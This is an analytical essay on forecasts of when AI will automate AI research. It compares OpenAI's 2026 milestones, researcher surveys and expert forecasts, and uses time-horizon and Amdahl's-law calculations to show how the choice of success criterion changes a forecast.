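In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached its first milestone, an automated research intern that works on well-defined tasks people give it. The second milestone, an automated AI researcher due by March 2028, is meant to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that this system would set its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI's announcement doesn't claim that much autonomy, and it gives no test for whether the second milestone has been reached.

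The announcement does contain a lot of evidence about how OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counted an agent-workday as eight hours of running time, although Kahn describes the figure as more than three days of research output. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach therefore adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

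The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown greatly, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

Success rates are more informative than running time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. It left out cases in which the classifier was uncertain, which could make the measured rates too high or too low.

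People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that the need for steering grows with a task's complexity, so the tasks of a few days that its definition of an intern includes probably needed more. The claim to have built an intern can still be true, because an intern by definition works under direction, but much has to change in the 18 months before the second deadline.

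High-level planning made up only a "minimal fraction" of the text the agents produced. The amount of text is a crude measure of influence, because deciding to drop a project may take one sentence, while writing its code may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI's evidence is much stronger for building and running experiments than for choosing questions, which the second milestone would require if Kahn's description is right.

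Some of the strongest evidence is informal. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because agents now solve so many of these problems. The agents' troubleshooting removes delays in developing the next model, though peer reviewers would never see it.

### Professors who expect automation soon, and company researchers with doubts

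Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some university researchers evidently expect early automation too, since the co-authors also include many academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song, Andrew Barto and Jeff Clune, who helped to create The AI Scientist.

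Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is digital and has "many clear measures of success". AI companies also have a strong competitive reason to automate it and plenty of data on how their staff work. This argument relies mostly on the model-improvement criterion. They mention The AI Scientist's successful workshop submission, but more of their evidence concerns work inside companies. Anthropic, for instance, reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

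The paper also extrapolates recent trends to suggest that AI will be able to complete projects lasting months by mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's deadline. Chan and colleagues call this tentative and list weaknesses in today's systems. GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

The list of co-authors doesn't show how common such views are in universities, because people sign papers they agree with. Hinton and Bengio had also warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years. But neither is selling a frontier company's product, so their forecast is unlikely to be commercial exaggeration.

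Some company researchers doubt how much difference automation will make. Sixteen of the 25 participants interviewed by Field and colleagues gave technical reasons to doubt that progress would become explosive. At least two of those sixteen had worked at a frontier company, since only fourteen of the 25 never had. One current company researcher expected automation to increase gradually, and objected to treating it as something that will suddenly start working one day. Another thought that AI might automate research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

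These doubts concern the consequences of automation more than its feasibility. A company researcher may be confident that agents will soon improve models but still expect shortages of computation or data to keep progress at an ordinary pace. Pachocki raises a different concern in an essay that Kahn reports, where he wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research "is not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved in the process.

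### What published researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about several of these achievements separately, in the largest survey of the field's researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). For each milestone, they combined the answers into one forecast and reported the year by which it gave a 50% chance of success. A milestone counted as met once a well-funded laboratory could build the technology within a year, even if nobody used it.

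| Milestone for AI | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model so that it scores higher on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 |
| Answer a given research question in a paper good enough for such a conference | 2042 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 |
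| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | Between 2050 and 2116 |
| Do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The first and third rows are close to the two research criteria. Respondents expected AI to raise a score at least 14 years before it could write an acceptable paper, even though AI would be given the research question for the paper. But each person was asked about only four of the 39 tasks, so few compared these two directly.

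The order looks right so far, but the dates look much too late. Lim and colleagues found that agents had reached the first milestone by 2026, and Zochi came close to the third in 2025 with some human help. In mathematics, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, though the respondents had not expected a result of that kind until 2050.

Two forecasts in the table are also inconsistent. A machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every job, but the forecasts for the two are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap and suspect that the wording of the questions caused much of it. Wording also affected the forecast of when AI would have an even chance of doing every task, which was 17 years away when they asked for the year and 34 when they named years and asked for probabilities.

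The forecast for the job of AI researcher deserves particular caution, because it moved so far between two surveys that it is weak evidence of the actual date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of the paper (2025), report that people skipped this question more often than any other, though about 90% still answered it. Among people who had to name a year, the forecast was about 22 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, with a 95% interval from 9 to 35 years. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, put the overall shift at a quarter of a century. The surveys were 14 months apart, and ChatGPT came out between them.

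Respondents may also have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate. They expected AI to replace surgeons before AI researchers. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, more of them chose one in computing or mathematics than in any other field.

### Who gets into a survey of authors

Everyone in the survey had published in 2022 at one of six leading conferences and journals, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so every respondent had recently met the publishable-novelty criterion. The survey would have excluded the engineer who wrote the cookie-notice filter and a company researcher whose best work had all gone into unpublished models.

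Of the people who received an invitation, 15% took part. Grace and colleagues looked up the employers of a sample and found that industry workers were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. The survey therefore leaves out unpublished company researchers and underrepresents published ones.

Among those who answered, working in industry seems to have made little difference. The paper names a few characteristics that were associated with different answers about the arrival or effects of human-level AI, and employer isn't one of them. This is some evidence against a deep divide between companies and universities. But the survey covers only people who publish, and "industry" includes thousands of researchers who have never worked at a frontier company, so the survey could miss the divide in the interviews even if it is real.

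The survey conflicts with the interviews on two other points. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected AI to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, whereas interviewees had reported widespread scepticism in China. The median respondent also gave about even odds that, once AI did nearly all research and development, it would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Academics who publish may be less dismissive of an intelligence explosion than the interviews suggest, at least when they answer anonymously and don't risk being called crackpots.

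The same team also ran a 2024 round of the survey. Katja Grace told AlexChalk in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon" (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk, 2025), but the journal version that appeared that October still covered only 2022 and 2023.

### More recent expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 survey that asked the panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

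In April and May 2026, the institute also asked about a much broader milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

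These dates barely conflict with the companies' date of 2028, because AI research is one occupation among hundreds in the institute's definition. An expert could accept OpenAI's deadline and still answer 2050, because the definition also covers the work of lawyers, architects and therapists. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028.

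### Positions from November 2026

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor had just seen a similar gap in the shadow evaluations of AI agents. For them, success means good open-ended work and real changes in how people live and work, and better benchmark scores would not establish either.

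Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast in the opposite direction that month. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel's milestone is demanding, because the best researchers also choose good problems, but his evidence comes from a field where computers can often check results. How well it supports the forecast depends on how much of AI development can be checked similarly.

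Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next", Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Neither event would follow simply from an agent improving a company's next model, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 deadline without Erdil having to change either estimate.

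Epoch AI compared how accurately two groups of forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so it gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

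## How does the choice of criterion change a forecast?

Suppose the engineer and the doctoral student from the earlier examples agree about what today's agents can do, but the engineer expects AI to automate AI research before 2030 and the student expects it several years later. Their criteria could cause this difference in three ways. The engineer may be predicting an easier achievement. She may count some results that the student ignores as progress. Or she may think that agents can take over a larger share of research, and so speed it up more. The inputs in the calculations below are illustrative unless they have a source.

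### A different finish line

METR measures how capable agents are by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent runs.

Say the engineer and the student both expect time horizons to double every four months, and both will call research automated once agents reach a horizon of one month. The engineer means projects that a metric can score. The student means open-ended projects, on which agents manage only tasks a sixteenth as long. Sixteen is 2^4, so the student has to wait for four more doublings, or 16 months. In general, if horizons double every *D* months and are *g* times shorter on open-ended work,

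extra wait = D × log₂(g).

| Doubling time | Horizon 4 times shorter | 16 times shorter | 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 47 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 80 months |

Chan and colleagues estimate that the actual doubling time was roughly seven months at first and has been about three months since 2024. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, the same sixteenfold gap would add four years to the forecast.

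The nearest actual estimate of such a gap comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). In early 2026 he thought that agents' time horizon was about 20 times longer on coding tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks, where he had expected it to be four times longer. He also thought that the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's. Together, these estimates put the horizon on the easy-to-check coding tasks at 40 to 60 times the horizon on typical company tasks, a gap of about two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Two employees of the same company could therefore disagree by about two years if one was thinking of those coding tasks and the other of ordinary work.

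These are one researcher's estimates, but his own trials are consistent with them. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. He attributed the limited progress mainly to the agents' weak ideas and poor choice of which to pursue.

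The formula assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, which has some support. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, though at very different levels, and *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine learning tasks, reports a doubling time of 4.8 months. But all these tasks have clear scores, and Greenblatt thinks that agents' judgement improves substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out work. If so, the slower rate applies to all seven of the student's doublings, not only the extra four. If the engineer's three doublings take four months each and the student's seven take 12 months each, the engineer waits one year and the student waits seven.

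The choice of criterion can change a single person's forecast by years. Greenblatt's median date for when a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 is early 2031. His median for AI that outperforms the top human experts is about three and a half years later. METR describes similar confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use it whenever models help to improve models, and others only when AI does so without human help or makes growth faster than exponential.

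### Different evidence of progress

The two forecasters may also read the same experiment differently without either misunderstanding it. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects, but the expert judges rejected both papers. An engineer will see agents that can already do a large part of her job, while a student who needs accepted papers will see two failures in two attempts.

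A series of rejections can also hide steady improvement. Suppose a good paper has to meet 14 requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 70%, the agent meets all 14 in 0.7% of its papers. At 90% it succeeds 23% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 75% of the time. A forecaster who counts only acceptances would see almost none for years and then a sudden jump.

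The online essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests 12 models on reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper, in which two programs debate what a picture shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but models had been meeting more of the task's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. The essay suggests that research ideas may be improving in the same unnoticed way. That is possible, but this task had a known answer, so its requirements could be listed in advance. In original research, much of the difficulty is deciding what the requirements are.

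Automatic scores can mislead in the opposite direction. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large software projects and found that they often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes, because it lacked tests or was poorly written. The engineer may therefore overestimate progress if she relies on automatic scores, and the student may underestimate it by counting only finished papers. Most available benchmarks favour the engineer's reading. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that these benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than how well AI comes up with research ideas or chooses among them.

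Toner and colleagues concluded from their workshop that people's expectations rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new results might not resolve their disagreement. If the next generation of agents doubles every benchmark score but still writes papers that reviewers reject, the engineer and the student could each become more confident in their own forecast.

### A different share of research

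The criterion also affects how much of research a forecaster thinks agents can speed up. Let *p* be that share of the work, measured by the time it takes now, and let *s* be how many times faster agents make it. The speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part AI can't speed up.

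Suppose the engineer thinks that a metric can check 90% of research, and that agents make this part ten times as fast. Research as a whole then becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3, times as fast. If the student thinks the share is 50%, the same agents make research only 1.8 times as fast, as in the earlier example where AI improved one of two equal steps. However fast agents become, the overall speed-up can't exceed 10 by the engineer's estimate or 2 by the student's. The two can therefore agree about how good agents are at the work they do and still disagree about whether progress will become explosive.

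The share of research tasks that AI can do won't stay fixed, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this share from the amount of work AI gets done with a given amount of computing power, and lets both depend on how advanced AI is. In the student's case, making agents a thousand times as fast instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. Raising the share from 50% to 90%, with agents still only ten times as fast, would raise it to 5.3. A forecaster who expects explosive progress therefore needs to believe that agents will take over more kinds of research, not only get faster at the kinds they do now.

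Some calculations of explosive progress assume that AI has already fully automated AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress could then rise tenfold in about a year and a half if no other bottleneck emerged. The estimate relies on past returns to research effort in three subfields of AI. For two of them, the range of plausible returns includes values at which progress would slow down instead. A forecaster who thinks people will still have to do even a tenth of the work can't use this calculation.

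Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI already is to speeding up its own development with no additional staff or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On rough assumptions, this acceleration would begin if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

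The 9% figure holds only if the fourfold gain applies to all research. By Amdahl's law, if it applied to 90% of the work, research would become 3.1 times as fast, a gain of 7% per point. If it applied to half, research would become 1.6 times as fast, a gain of 3% per point. Even infinitely fast agents could add no more than about 4% per point over the same 16 points if that share stayed at 50%. If it stayed at 90%, the limit would be about 15%, right at the threshold. So, starting from the same survey of Anthropic's staff, the engineer can think an acceleration is within reach while the student can think it impossible without a change in what agents can do.

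Neither 50% nor 90% is a measurement. Greenblatt thinks that not much of AI companies' current research is easy and cheap to check and also needs no new ideas. His examples of such work include building well-specified internal tools and writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise description. Optimising a full-sized training run often doesn't qualify, because testing the change is expensive. So a company researcher who accepts the model-improvement criterion should not assume that having a metric makes 90% of the job automatable.

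Amdahl's law may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes more of one kind of work can't replace another. Greenblatt often made up for his agents' poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. If thousands of less carefully chosen experiments can partly replace one well-chosen one, speeding up experiments will help more than the formula implies.

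### Limits on computing power

Agents can write an experiment's code in minutes, but they still need chips to run the experiment. Suppose that researchers spend a fifth of their time waiting for training runs that agents can't shorten, and that this waiting falls within the share of work that a metric can check. The share that agents can speed up then falls from 90% to 70% for the engineer, which lowers her expected speed-up from 5.3 to 2.7. For the student, the share falls from 50% to 30% and the speed-up from 1.8 to 1.4, so the two forecasts are also closer together.

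The engineer's forecast depends more on computing power, because improving a metric through thousands of trials requires running them all. Experiments already use most of the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Running the agents also takes computing power, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

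It is unclear how much scarce computing power would limit AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in their basic estimate, but in a second, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, the two are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. The answer depends largely on whether researchers can keep learning from small experiments as the largest models grow. If useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the main training run, a large supply of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

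### Other explanations of the divide

Company researchers and academics differed in their forecasts even though Field and colleagues had given them the same definition of automated AI research, which is evidence that the criterion doesn't fully explain the difference. Some participants may have kept their own standard in mind, as the Stanford student evidently did. The criterion could also have influenced them in the other two ways, which a shared definition wouldn't prevent. But the explanations that participants themselves gave could still account for much of the difference.

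Companies tend to attract people who already expect rapid progress. This is hard to separate from the effect of the criterion, because people who think better benchmark scores are what matters have another reason to prefer a company to a university.

Financial and reputational incentives should affect public statements most. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity and still found a divide, which suggests that incentives aren't the only cause. However, people may come to believe what they have an incentive to say.

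Access to unreleased models probably explains less of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts than it seems to. If a company's internal models are four months ahead and horizons double every four months, outsiders are one doubling behind, but their forecasts would be only about four months too late if they extrapolated the same trend from public models. Private knowledge of the trend itself could matter far more. For a goal seven doublings away, a researcher who knows that horizons double every four months will expect to reach it in 28 months, while one who believes they double once a year will expect it to take seven years.

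Scepticism could lead academics to forecast later dates for any milestone. Doubting every claim is useful when reviewing papers, but the habit would make academics slow to recognise true ones.

### A study that would separate the explanations

The 2023 survey comes close to testing directly how the criterion changes a forecast. Its forecasts for raising a benchmark score and for writing a publishable paper were at least 14 years apart, which suggests that the choice of milestone matters a great deal. But few respondents gave dates for both, and the survey wasn't designed to compare frontier companies with universities.

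In a pilot study, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 8% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that estimates rose to 18% when forecasters supposed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started at 20%, so supposing a specific research milestone roughly doubled their estimate. However, METR didn't ask them to compare two meanings of successful research.

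A decisive study would ask several hundred researchers, half from frontier companies and half from universities, for three dates. They would first say when AI will automate AI research, with no definition. They would then date two fixed milestones, in random order:

- **Model milestone:** without people choosing its experiments, an AI system finds changes that together give a frontier company's next model a compute multiplier of at least 1.5, for no more than a human team would cost.
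- **Paper milestone:** an AI system chooses its own questions and writes 20 papers. A leading conference accepts at least five after blind review, the developer reports every submission, and independent researchers confirm that the code supports the results.

Suppose a survey asks when AI will do successful research without defining success, and company researchers' median answer is eight years earlier than academics'. If the gap shrinks to one year both when success is defined as improving a model and when it is defined as producing a publishable paper, the groups' different criteria account for about seven eighths of the original gap. Company researchers' answer to the undefined question should then also be close to their date for model improvement, and academics' answer should be close to their date for a publishable paper. If the gap stays near eight years under both definitions, the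 difference in criteria explains almost none of it.

The study needs to be large because people's forecasts vary widely. If the forecast dates within each group have a standard deviation of eight years, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.8 years with 200 people in each group. With seven company researchers and nine academics, as in the interviews, the standard error would be four years.

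Each rival explanation needs an extra step, because all of them could leave a gap on the fixed milestones:

| Explanation | Extra step | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins a company | Question doctoral students before they take jobs, and again two years later | Future company employees already give earlier dates, and the job changes them little |
| Incentives | Have a random half answer publicly, and the rest anonymously with payment for accuracy | The gap is much smaller among the anonymous group |
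| Access to unreleased models | Give a random half of the academics a month with a company's internal models and results | Their dates move towards the company researchers' |
| Academic scepticism | Ask for forecasts about unrelated technologies, such as fusion power | Academics give later dates for those too |

The study should also ask each person what share of AI research a metric can check and how much agents will speed up that share. If applying Amdahl's law to these answers predicts who expects explosive progress equally well among company researchers and academics, the two groups disagree mostly about the share. The study could then show everyone the same new result, such as an agent that completes the engineering but writes a poor paper, to test whether company researchers bring their forecast dates forward more than academics do.

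Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to account for limits on computing power, which is to ask managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, even an engineer who is right about the 90% should expect a speed-up smaller than 5.3.

The result would be especially informative if the two groups agreed on the model milestone but remained years apart on the paper milestone. They would then disagree about how soon AI can do open-ended research, and no better definition would resolve that disagreement.
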